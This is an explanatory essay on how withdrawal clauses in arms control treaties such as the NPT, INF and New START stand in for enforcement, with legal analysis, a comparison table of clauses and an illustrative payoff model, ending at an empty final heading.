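# Withdrawal clauses as a substitute for enforcement in arms control treaties

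## What a withdrawal clause is and how it comes to replace enforcement

A withdrawal clause is the part of a treaty that lets a member state leave without the other members' consent. In arms control, it is usually a supreme-interests clause, which allows a state to leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state makes that judgment itself. It must then give notice, typically three or six months ahead, and the treaty still binds it during that period.

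A withdrawal clause is meant for emergencies, but it has often served as a substitute for enforcement because most arms control treaties provide very few ways to act against a member that breaks them. Governments accused of cheating have withdrawn to escape a treaty's rules, and governments that thought another member was cheating have withdrawn because they had no better response.

### Inspectors, but no court and no police

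Treaties bind only the states that consent to them. States that join must keep their promises in good faith, a rule lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). Any court or police force that could hold them to those promises would also need their consent, which states have mostly not given where weapons are concerned. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction), notes that the international system has no supreme body with the authority to punish violations, so each treaty has whatever compliance measures its negotiators could agree on. The oldest treaties had almost none. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war, did not require reporting or inspections.

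Newer treaties have inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does similar work. Both answer to boards of member governments, and these boards have modest powers. According to *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), the IAEA's board can call for the return of materials and equipment, suspend a state's membership or its cooperation with the agency, and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The right to inspect is also weaker than it sounds. The IAEA can request a special inspection when a state's own information looks inadequate, but by 2019 it had done so only twice, in 1992 at Romania's request and in 1993 in North Korea, which refused.

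Going to court is even harder. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members take a dispute there only "by mutual consent", so an accused state could block the case. Dunworth reports that no member has ever tried to bring one. The Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament, but only the United Kingdom had both joined the relevant treaty and accepted the court's general jurisdiction. The case against it failed too, because the court found no evidence that the two countries had a dispute it could judge when the case was filed.

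That leaves the Security Council, which can impose sanctions and in extreme cases authorize force, but only if none of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes the measure. Revill and colleagues conclude that political division has in many cases kept the Council from enforcing these treaties reliably, particularly when the accused is a permanent member or a close ally of one. Under a treaty between the United States and Russia, the accused would always be a permanent member.

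Revill and colleagues nevertheless describe significant violations as rare. EUNPDC eLearning, a course from the European Union's non-proliferation consortium, attributes the often high rate of compliance to self-interest, a desire for reciprocity, respect for norms and concern for reputation. Weak enforcement matters in the few hard cases, where the governments that cared most have left the treaty or worked outside it, through their own sanctions, side deals with the accused state or military strikes.

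### The main treaties and how their duties stop

Much of the history involves four treaties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which nearly every country has joined, all members but five promise to accept safeguards and never acquire nuclear weapons, while the five promise to negotiate disarmament. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It led them to destroy 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. The New START treaty of 2010 capped each side's deployed strategic nuclear warheads at 1,550.

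Only the NPT is still in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that the US and Russian nuclear arsenals have since been under no legally binding limits, for the first time in decades.

A *breach* is a violation by a state that is still a member. It is unlawful and often secret. A serious enough breach is a *material breach*, which lets the other parties suspend or end the treaty under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general rulebook on how treaties begin, work and end. *Suspension* temporarily halts treaty duties while the treaty itself stays in existence. *Withdrawal* is the legal act by which one state ends its own membership, under the treaty's terms and without the others' consent.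 *Expiry* happens automatically when the treaty reaches its end date.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the United States declared Russia in material breach of the treaty in December 2018 and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019, the United States suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice that it would withdraw. Russia soon announced a suspension too. Both countries remained parties to the treaty until the US withdrawal took effect on 2 August, although both had declared that they would not perform it.

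New START ended without either party withdrawing. In February 2023 Russia announced it was suspending the treaty, citing US support for Ukraine. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia promised to respect the limits on weapons but stopped meeting its verification duties. The United States called the suspension unlawful and listed Russia as noncompliant. There was no court to decide whether Russia had suspended the treaty or breached it, so the dispute lasted until the treaty expired. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year without verification, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found no sign of a US response before the deadline.

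Of these distinctions, the one between withdrawal and breach matters most for enforcement. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argues that the two have different consequences, although many people treat withdrawal as a kind of breach. A departing state has to announce its plans to its treaty partners, whereas a cheating state hides what it does. Withdrawal is also lawful, so a state that follows the procedure doesn't have to defend its later conduct before any tribunal the treaty created, and the treaty's own sanctions don't apply to it. Nor can the remaining members respond by withholding their own performance, as they usually could after a breach. They can still punish the departing state by means outside the treaty, if they have any and can agree to use them.

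### What the Vienna Convention permits

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. A withdrawal clause therefore gives permission in advance, and a state that meets its conditions can leave even if the other parties object.

If a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 sets a presumption against withdrawal. A state may withdraw only if it can establish that the parties meant to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. Lawyers still disagree about this rule. Some regard withdrawal as an inherent right that a state keeps unless it has clearly given it up. Others think certain agreements, usually peace treaties and border settlements, must be permanent to be useful. Helfer thinks the debate has made little progress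 and largely reflects what each author would like the law to be. The debate has little bearing on the treaties described above, because their negotiators wrote the right to withdraw into the text.

Under Article 70, a state has no further duty to perform the treaty from the date its withdrawal takes effect. But leaving does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that arose while the state was a member. Suppose a government builds a banned weapon in secret for two years, gives three months' notice and leaves. Its work on the weapon during those two years remains a violation, as does any during the notice period. If it continues the same work after the withdrawal takes effect, that work does not violate the treaty.

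A state that withdraws from a treaty may still be bound by other law. Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties preserves any duty that a state would have independently of the treaty, and Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, applies this to customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice. A country that left the Chemical Weapons Convention would still be barred from using poison gas in war, because customary law also prohibits it. Customary law does much less to restrict building or owning weapons, which is what most arms control treaties are about.

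Article 70 is a serious legal obstacle to violating a treaty and then withdrawing, but it is hard to apply in practice. Although the other members keep their complaint about the two years of secret work, inspectors' right of entry generally comes from the treaty or an agreement tied to it, so withdrawal makes the evidence harder to collect when it is most needed. Complaints about past violations must also go to the same institutions as complaints about current ones, either a court without jurisdiction or the Security Council, where five members hold vetoes.

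Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the withdrawal takes effect, so the notice period is a time for bargaining as well as a delay. The Gambia and South Africa revoked their notices after announcing that they would leave the International Criminal Court.

### The accused state, the injured state and the unrelated exit

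Withdrawal can take the place of enforcement whether it is the accused state or its accuser that leaves the treaty. In the first case, which can be called the accused state's exit, a government suspected of cheating leaves so that the rules no longer apply to it. Inspectors find something they can't explain and report it to their board, which refers the matter to the Security Council. While the Council argues, the accused government gives notice. When the notice period ends, the inspectors leave, and continuing the suspicious activity is no longer a new violation. Other governments may dislike the activity as much as before, but it is harder to rally support for sanctions against a country that is no longer breaking its word.

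This is an old pattern. In the decade before the Second World War, Germany, Italy and Japan used their right to leave the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. By Helfer's account, in doing so they avoided even the mild sanctions the League had tried to impose. In arms control, the leading example is North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003 after violating it. Iran, under heavy US pressure over its nuclear programme, was still a member in mid-November 2026, but its parliament was debating whether to leave (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

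The injured state, by contrast, leaves because it believes that another member is cheating, cannot make it stop, and does not want to be the only one still keeping the rules. The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty is a good example. The United States had accused Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, and Russia's veto ruled out enforcement through the Security Council. In the Department of Defense's *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (2019), Esper called the withdrawal "a direct result" of Russian violations over many years and said that the United States would not remain in a treaty that Russia was deliberately violating.

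Dunworth classes this kind of withdrawal as "a lawful enforcement measure" and gives the INF case as an example. The withdrawal was lawful, but "enforcement" seems too strong a word. Dunworth defines enforcement as action to induce or force compliance, and Russia did not return to compliance. After 2 August 2019 it no longer had an INF Treaty with the United States to comply with. The United States gained the freedom to build missiles of the same class, which Esper said the Pentagon would now "fully pursue". The threat of leaving might have worked as enforcement if Russia had valued the treaty enough to give up the missile. Leaving only meant that the violation no longer put the United States at a disadvantage under the treaty. The violation was also not the only motive. When President Trump announced the plan to withdraw in October 2018, he also cited the missiles of China, which had never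 been a party to the treaty.

Some withdrawals are unrelated to cheating, and the US exit from the ABM Treaty is the main example. The treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript* of the announcement, he said the treaty hindered the development of defences against missiles from terrorists or "rogue" states. The formal note to Moscow, which the Arms Control Association summarized, also cited other countries and non-state groups that were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles.

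The withdrawal was still related to compliance. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observes that the United States left because its planned missile defences would have violated the treaty. It used the clause to avoid a future breach, whereas North Korea used a similar clause after committing one. Ahlström found neither government's stated reasons persuasive, saw no negative consequences for either, and worried that this would make the next withdrawal easier. The study dates from 2004, two years before the Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea.

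## The parts of a withdrawal clause: reasons, notice and who is told

North Korea and the United States left their treaties under almost identical clauses. Both follow Article IV of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The best-known version, Article X.1 of the NPT, requires a state that invokes its supreme interests to give every other party and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of the extraordinary events behind its decision.

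*The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) traces where each part of the clause came from, relying mainly on Mohamed Shaker's 1980 history of the treaty. The supreme-interests test, the three months' notice and the duty to tell all other parties came from the test ban. The NPT's drafters added the requirements to notify the Security Council and state reasons. Shaker described these additions as a "brake on hasty withdrawal action" that left the basic right to withdraw untouched.

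### Article X.1, phrase by phrase

The clause describes withdrawal as something a state does "in exercising its national sovereignty", but attaches conditions to this right. The wording was a compromise between the two main drafters. The Soviet Union thought a detailed clause unnecessary because any state could leave any treaty, and it worried that including one would suggest the right existed only where a treaty granted it. The United States insisted on a clause, saying the Senate would not ratify the treaty without one, though Nielsen and Simpson find it unclear why.

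The words "if it decides" leave the judgment to the departing state. Some governments wanted to make leaving even easier. Brazil proposed in 1967 that a state could leave over circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" its supreme interest, so a possibility would have been enough. Nigeria wanted to list specific grounds, including other states' refusal to join if that threatened the balance of power in a member's region. Canada objected that this ground could delay ratification. Egypt, by contrast, argued that withdrawal should not be a matter of absolute discretion, and should depend on a violation of the treaty or on a third state supplying nuclear weapons to another. None of these proposals made it into the treaty.

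The drafters made "extraordinary events" vague on purpose. In the test ban talks, negotiators had discussed three grounds for leaving: a violation by another party, a dangerous test by a country outside the treaty, and an explosion that nobody could trace. The Soviet Union did not want the text to single out potential nuclear powers such as China, so the negotiators settled on events "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", which covered China without naming it.

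The same vagueness helped bring reluctant countries into the NPT. Italy and West Germany feared that NATO might dissolve, and wanted to keep the option of a shared European nuclear force. Because each state would judge events for itself, the two countries could assume that the end of NATO would free them to leave. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, said that the dissolution of NATO or the outbreak of war would qualify. US officials also emphasized violations by other parties. States without nuclear weapons argued that a blatant failure to disarm might count as well, and Burma proposed saying so in the clause.

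This history makes it hard to read "extraordinary" strictly. In *Going, Going, Gone?*, Evans (2021) rejects a test that would count an event only if the parties could not have foreseen it or had thought it very unlikely. Many governments in the negotiations treated another party's violation as a possible ground for withdrawal, and anyone who signs an arms control treaty can foresee cheating. An event does have to go beyond the normal business of international relations, but that requirement excludes very little.

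The treaty does not define "supreme interests" either. Lawyers generally take the phrase to mean national security. In 1968 Nigeria proposed "national interests" instead. The drafters kept the original wording, which suggests that they wanted a stricter standard, but they did not explain how much stricter.

The three-month notice period drew no notable objection, according to Shaker, but who should receive the notice was more controversial. Brazil wanted to inform only the three depositaries, the governments that keep the NPT's official records. It objected to involving the Security Council, arguing that a withdrawal was not automatically the Council's concern and that some Council members might not belong to the treaty. Shaker thought the Council was a suitable recipient because a state leaving the treaty might be about to acquire nuclear weapons. The Council had already adopted a resolution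 on security guarantees, and the UN Charter allowed it to investigate dangerous situations.

Romania tried to delete the requirement to state reasons, arguing that the content of the statement was entirely a matter for the departing government. Nielsen and Simpson think the requirement is useful because a government that has to name specific events gives others something to answer, and an illegitimate withdrawal becomes easier to recognize. Neither the test ban nor the other arms control treaties of the time had required such a statement.

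Nielsen and Simpson also found that the drafters discussed withdrawal in response to a violation by another member or a threatening act by a country outside the treaty. The drafters seem to have given little thought to a state that left when neither had happened, such as one that was itself accused of a violation. They also made leaving easier for an injured state than the law on material breach does, since the state could withdraw on its own judgment without establishing that a breach had occurred.

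### Who can review the state's reasons

Lawyers disagree about whether anyone else can judge a state's reasons for leaving. Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argues that the decision belongs to the departing state alone, because the phrase "if it decides" comes before the list of conditions and therefore covers all of them. The statement of reasons also need only contain the events that the state itself "regards" as having jeopardized its interests. Lawyers call a clause that leaves these judgments to the state *auto-interpretive*.

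Shaker's history reached the same conclusion as Joyner, and Evans adds that the treaty provides no procedure for reviewing a withdrawal. The US government conceded in a 2007 working paper that the NPT gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal whose reasons are "frivolous or improper". This concession carries some weight because the paper was about deterring treaty violators from leaving, and a power to block them would have served that aim.

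George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who had both helped to negotiate the NPT, took the other side in 2005, writing that North Korea's stated reasons did not meet the standards of the clause. North Korea had complained about the unresolved state of war in Korea and the US nuclear arsenal. Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, argued in 2008 that neither could be an extraordinary event because both had existed when North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. Governments have occasionally made similar objections. When North Korea first announced its withdrawal in 1993, Britain, Russia and the United States jointly questioned whether its grounds were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject.

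The text clearly supports Joyner's view of who decides. "It decides" and "it regards" both refer to the departing state, and no other body has a role in the decision. But the conditions must have some effect, because the drafters could have granted a plain right to leave on three months' notice and instead required a link to the treaty's subject and an explanation. A government that left the NPT over a fishing dispute would not be applying the clause, whatever it claimed to have decided.

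The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Joyner accepts that a state must act in good faith, so its reasons must be sincere. Bedjaoui's objection works quite well as an argument about good faith. If a government joined a treaty despite a threat and later cites the same threat as its reason for leaving, others have cause to doubt that this is the real reason. A state that leaves to continue a secret weapons programme would also be acting in bad faith.

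Proving that a state's reasons are a pretext requires evidence of what its government was really trying to do, and there is usually no court with jurisdiction to hear the case. The Security Council receives the notice, but the NPT does not authorize it to rule on whether the withdrawal is valid. Nielsen and Simpson think the Council may review and criticize the reasons but may not veto the withdrawal. The Council can also decide that the withdrawal threatens international peace and impose sanctions, but that power comes from the UN Charter and would exist even if the state's reasons were good. The consequences of giving weak reasons are therefore mainly political. Evans expects other governments to be more accepting of a state that can point to real events than of one that offers feeble excuses.

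The parties could settle the meaning of the clause by agreement, since the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account a later agreement between the parties about what it means. Nielsen (2008), in *Interpreting the withdrawal clause*, suggested attaching such an agreement to the final document of the NPT's 2010 review conference. That would have required consensus, which only three of the first seven review conferences had achieved. The agreement would also have had to be separate and explicit, because the US State Department regarded the final documents themselves as political statements without legal force.

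### What happens if the notice is defective

A state might also leave without proper notice, as North Korea did in 2003 when it gave one day. Helfer holds in *Terminating Treaties* that an exit that breaks the treaty's conditions has no effect. The state remains a member and may be in breach if it stops performing its duties.

Joyner takes the opposite view, following the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada. They read notice as a duty that comes with withdrawal, and think a withdrawal can be valid even if the state fails to give notice. The state would owe some form of reparation, although Asada concedes that this is largely theoretical. Asada compares this duty to the UN Charter's requirement that states report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. States usually fail to report, but their acts still count as self-defence.

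The grammar of Article X.1 gives Asada some support. The right to leave depends on an "if" clause, while the notice requirement appears in a separate sentence about what the state "shall" do. But if a state can ignore the notice period and owe only theoretical reparation, the period protects nobody. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention also favours Helfer's view, since the notice period is part of the treaty's own exit procedure.

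A sensible middle position is that giving too little notice delays a withdrawal but does not cancel it. Other governments would still have the full notice period to bargain, and a procedural mistake would not bind a state to the treaty forever. This position fits Asada's conclusion that North Korea's withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, three months after it was announced.

### How other treaties changed the formula

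Later treaties mostly kept the 1963 test but varied the notice period, the recipients of notice and the special conditions. In the comparison below, "test" means the supreme-interests test.

| Treaty and article | Notice period | Reasons required | Who is notified | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963, Art. IV | 3 months | Test, but no statement | All other parties | None |
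| NPT, 1968, Art. X.1 | 3 months | Test and statement of events | All other parties and the Security Council | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972, Art. XIII | 3 months | Test and statement of events | All other parties and the Security Council | None |
| ABM Treaty, 1972, Art. XV | 6 months | Test and statement of events | The other party | None |
| INF Treaty, 1987, Art. XV | 6 months | Test and statement of events | The other party | None |
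| START I, 1991, Art. XVII | 6 months | Test and statement of events | The other party | None |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992, Art. XV | 6 months | None | A depositary and all other parties | The parties must meet 30 to 60 days after the notice to consider its effects |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993, Art. XVI | 90 days | Test and statement of events | All other parties, the Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Duties under other international law continue, particularly the 1925 Geneva Protocol |
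| Ottawa landmine convention, 1997, Art. 20 | 6 months | Full explanation, but no test | All other parties, the depositary and the Security Council | A state at war when the period ends cannot leave until the conflict is over |
| New START, 2010, Art. XIV | 3 months | Test and statement of events | The other party | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017, Art. 17 | 12 months | Test and statement of events | The depositary | A state at war when the period ends remains bound until it is no longer a party to the conflict |

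Nine of the eleven treaties use the supreme-interests test. The exceptions are the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and the Ottawa convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Arms control treaties require more explanation for withdrawal than most treaties do. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that the large majority of exit clauses require no justification, and that a typical notice is a formulaic letter of two or three paragraphs.

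The ban on leaving during a war is the most demanding condition in the table. It follows the Geneva Conventions of 1949, the main treaties on the treatment of war victims, which also postpone a withdrawal until an existing conflict has ended. The ban is severe for a weapons treaty because a government is most likely to want the forbidden weapon, and to believe that its supreme interests are in danger, during a war. It largely removes the right to leave in an emergency that the 1963 clause was meant to provide. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined the 2017 treaty, so its withdrawal clause has never applied to them.

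These two treaties also avoid the argument over defective notice. They provide that a withdrawal "shall only take effect" once the notice period has passed, which makes the delay part of the withdrawal itself. New START was similarly clear that it would end three months after the other party received the notice, unless the notice gave a later date. A sentence like this in the NPT could have prevented a lot of later argument.

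### How long notice periods usually are

Three months is short by the standards of other treaties. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied a random sample of 142 agreements registered with the United Nations. According to Helfer's summary, 60 percent had an exit clause, and the most common notice periods were twelve and six months. Of the eleven treaties in the table, five have notice periods of about three months, five have six months, and only the 2017 treaty has twelve.

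Human rights agreements in the sample nearly always had an exit clause, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Helfer cautions that most of the sampled agreements were between two states and that exit clauses may be more common in treaties with more parties. An agreement that has an end date also has less need of an exit clause, and *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book, reports that the typical agreement in its sample has one. Evans notes that most nuclear arms control treaties have no end date, which makes the withdrawal clause much more important.

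Koremenos and Nau also tested why notice periods differ and found that they tend to be longer in treaties dealing with an *enforcement problem*, where members have an incentive to cheat or to benefit from others' restraint without contributing. The reasoning is that a state gains less from abandoning its partners if they have time to react. According to Koremenos (2009), *The Continent of International Law*, one group of researchers in the underlying data project identified the problems each agreement was meant to solve and a separate group recorded its provisions, so knowledge of a treaty's notice period could not influence the judgment about its purpose.

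Arms control doesn't fit this finding well. Parties to arms control treaties have strong incentives to cheat, which should lead to long notice periods, yet many of the major treaties have some of the shortest. The finding is a tendency across trade, environmental, human rights and security agreements, so exceptions are to be expected. Notice periods are also short because a government that gives up a weapon wants to be able to get it back quickly if a threat appears, and may refuse to join if it has to wait a year. More generally, Helfer writes that making exit too easy invites opportunism, while making it too hard may prevent agreement or lead states to violate the treaty instead of leaving it.

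Another tool is the *waiting period*, a set number of years after a treaty begins when no member may leave. Koremenos and Nau found longer waiting periods in treaties dealing with a *commitment problem*, where governments worry that they or their successors will be tempted to change course. None of the eleven arms control treaties has a waiting period, so a member of the NPT could lawfully have announced its withdrawal the day after joining.

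Some evidence suggests that longer notice would not necessarily deter states from signing. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, examined 619 environmental agreements, mainly using data from 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements had them. This is only weak evidence about weapons treaties, because being bound to a fisheries agreement for an extra year is much less frightening than being unable to rearm.

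Peacock and colleagues also found that states were more likely to sign an agreement if they had signed others with the same type of withdrawal clause. They suggest that the same advisers work on many treaties, prefer familiar wording and like to confirm their earlier decisions. If arms control negotiators behave the same way, habit may partly explain why a formula chosen in 1963 to avoid naming China was still in use in 2017.

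## When leaving pays better than complying or cheating

Governments have good reasons to want withdrawal clauses, though habit may explain how the clauses are worded. A government signing a treaty doesn't know what its rivals, its technology or its own voters will be like in twenty years. Helfer, citing the lawyer Richard Bilder's 1981 book on managing the risks of international agreements, compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. If the treaty turns out badly, a member can end its commitment with little loss. This should persuade more states to join, and they may accept stricter limits than they would if they could never leave. Bilder also observed, in a passage Helfer quotes, that an agreement with easy withdrawal has less need of other, more specific protections.

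Some of the risks come from the treaty itself. In *Design Trade-Offs Under Power Asymmetry*, Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock (2021) consider environmental agreements that set up a regular conference of their members. Weaker states have little assurance that powerful ones will not abuse their position in the conference, and a withdrawal clause is one way to manage that uncertainty.

Like other insurance, a withdrawal clause can encourage bad behaviour. If withdrawal is easy, a state can leave, or threaten to, whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient. Its partners know this, so they have less reason to invest in the treaty. Helfer also describes a form of opportunism in which a state waits until its partners have done their part, then leaves before doing its own.

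A government could attract foreign factories by joining an investment treaty that forbids seizing them, then leave the treaty and seize them. To prevent this, many investment treaties bar withdrawal for the first ten years and protect existing investments even after a state has left. According to *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024), this protection lasts 20 years under the Energy Charter Treaty. A duty that still binds a state after it has left a treaty is called a *surviving obligation*.

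States withdraw from treaties fairly rarely. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, 191, or 3.5 percent, had at least one withdrawal. Some of these withdrawals were administrative, such as leaving an outdated labour convention to join its replacement.

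If withdrawal clauses work as insurance, they should affect which treaties states sign. Peacock and colleagues studied this in environmental agreements by modelling signatures as a growing network of links between states and treaties. They controlled for factors such as a treaty's subject, its popularity and the power of the state. Compared with treaties that required twelve months' notice, the odds that a state would sign were roughly eight to eleven times higher for treaties with longer notice periods and less than a fifth as high for those with shorter ones.

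States may want protection against other members leaving suddenly as well as a way out for themselves, but the evidence is weak. Only about 2 percent of the agreements required more than twelve months' notice, and in the earlier data, from 1994 to 2004, the effect was reversed. The study also found that states were much less likely to sign agreements that allowed sanctions or revocation in response to violations, so penalties may deter them more than long notice periods do.

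### How leaving differs from cheating

Theorists of international cooperation often use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated than if both defected. Helfer objects that the term "defecting" treats breach and withdrawal as the same thing, although they have different disadvantages.

A state that leaves gives up its seat at the treaty's meetings, its access to shared information and its say over new rules, all of which a state that cheats keeps until somebody finds out.

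A state that leaves faces only penalties from outside the treaty, such as cuts in trade or aid, and each government would prefer that others bear the cost of imposing them. Governments also have a selfish reason to hold back, since they may want to use the withdrawal clause themselves one day. For example, US law allows sanctions against countries that ignore international whaling rules, including countries outside the whaling convention, but studies that Helfer cites found that the United States had never imposed them.

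Governments are less likely to overlook a departure that involves nuclear weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2003 that leaving the NPT "does not get them off the hook of the Security Council". The NPT sets out no punishments for cheating or leaving. Koremenos (2011) argues that states sometimes omit punishments on purpose, to keep some flexibility or to bring very different countries into one treaty. Members still understand, on this account, that punishment is possible.

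Helfer expects withdrawal to do little harm to the reputation of a state that seldom leaves treaties, follows the procedure and explains itself, because it has shown that it follows the rules. A state that leaves after taking advantage of its partners gets much less credit. The United States stressed that North Korea had violated the NPT for several years before leaving, which made the withdrawal look much like the earlier cheating. Leaving a treaty altogether can even damage a state's reputation more than breaking one of its rules.

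In a 1984 experiment that Helfer describes, John Orbell and colleagues offered players in a Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed payoff if they left the game. Defectors left in greater numbers than cooperators, although the researchers had expected cooperators to leave because they earn less than defectors in this game. The researchers concluded that concern for the group had kept cooperators in. People playing for money are a poor guide to how governments behave, but the result fits the worry that an easy exit mainly attracts members who were already inclined to break the rules.

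### A simple model of the choice

Helfer suggested that researchers give withdrawal its own payoff in such games. The model below does this for a single state tempted by a banned weapon. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

M is the value of membership and B is the value of the banned capability. The other members catch a cheating state in time with probability q, in which case it incurs a penalty S and does not get the capability. A state that leaves gets the capability but loses M and incurs a further penalty R, so its losses total M + R. In the table, M = 3, B = 10 and S = 8.

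| Choice | Payoff | q = 0.2, R = 2 | q = 0.6, R = 2 | q = 0.6, R = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | M | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cheat | M + (1 − q)B − qS | 9.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Leave | B − R | 8 | 8 | 2 |

When inspectors catch only one cheat in five (q = 0.2), cheating is the state's best choice. If the members pay for better inspections and raise q to 0.6, cheating becomes worth less than complying, but the state leaves instead of complying, because leaving is worth 8. Complying becomes the best choice only when the exit cost, R, also rises to 8. Raising R alone is not enough, because the state would still cheat if q were 0.2.

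A state does better by leaving than by cheating when M + R, its loss from leaving, is less than q(B + S), its expected loss from getting caught. Complying is best when the chance of catching a cheat exceeds B/(B + S), about 0.56 here, and the loss from leaving exceeds B. The value of membership helps meet only the second condition, because an undetected cheat also enjoys the benefits of membership.

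M should include only what a state would lose by leaving. Helfer contrasts trade agreements, whose members can deny outsiders their low tariffs, with environmental treaties, whose benefits reach everyone. Arms control treaties fall in between. A state that leaves the NPT may lose nuclear supplies, but if its neighbours stay in, it still benefits from their promise not to build nuclear weapons.

Members can also write a penalty for leaving into the treaty. *I am leaving EU* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) gives the example of the Latin Monetary Union, which Belgium, France, Italy and Switzerland created in 1865. From 1885, a departing member had to buy back its silver from the other members' banks, although silver had lost much of its value against gold. The union held together until Switzerland left in 1926. Arms control treaties have mostly relied on informal penalties, which Ahlström's two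 cases suggest can be very small.

### Whether the others can respond in time

The model treats cheating and leaving as alternatives, but a state can do both by cheating in secret and leaving if the others find out. If they cannot stop it from finishing the weapon after it leaves, its payoff when they catch it is B − R instead of M − S. With q = 0.6 and R = 8, this strategy is worth 6.4, more than twice the value of complying, so the higher penalty for leaving is no longer enough to make complying the best choice. If the penalty for cheating also still applies after the state leaves, the value of the strategy drops to 1.6 and complying is best again.

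Penalties can only prevent the state from getting the weapon if they arrive early enough. That gives a timing condition:

**notice period + remaining breakout time > time the others need to decide and respond**

*Breakout time* is the time a state needs to obtain the banned capability once it stops complying. Suppose a state gives three months' notice of withdrawal and has a breakout time of two months. The other parties have five months to respond if the state respects the ban during the notice period. If they need eight months to agree on what the inspectors found, argue about it in the Security Council and impose sanctions, they will be three months late. If the state works on the weapon in secret from the day it gives notice, they have only two months.

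Helfer points to a potential design flaw in the NPT that makes the condition harder to meet. A member may build up a civilian nuclear programme under the treaty, leave on 90 days' notice and use the same facilities for weapons work. By the time it gives notice, it may have very little breakout time left. A treaty can prevent this by keeping members further from the banned capability, but how far it can keep them depends on the technology. For AI, this depends partly on how long a data centre takes to build. Members can also respond faster if they agree on their response in advance.

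A longer notice period is the easiest change to draft, but it applies to every member. Twelve months' notice would give the other members a year to deal with a state accused of a violation, but it would also hold an injured state to the treaty for a year while its rival kept building weapons. The injured state might suspend its obligations, citing a material breach, but the rival would probably deny the breach. Negotiators could set a long notice period for violators and a short one for their victims, but most arms control treaties give nobody the authority to decide which states are which.

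Negotiators of investment treaties face a similar dilemma. Countries whose firms invest abroad want to bind the host government, but the same terms limit their own freedom to regulate. Huikuri and Shim examined 2,536 of these treaties and calculated how many years each would stay in force if a member tried to end it the day after ratification. Democracies whose firms invested abroad had longer commitments with more autocratic partners than with democratic ones. They seem to have given up more of their own freedom when they trusted the other side less. The study found no such pattern when the investing country was an autocracy. Negotiators can fit the terms of these treaties to each partner because only two countries are involved, whereas in a treaty with nearly 200 members one clause has to serve them all.

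### What the model leaves out

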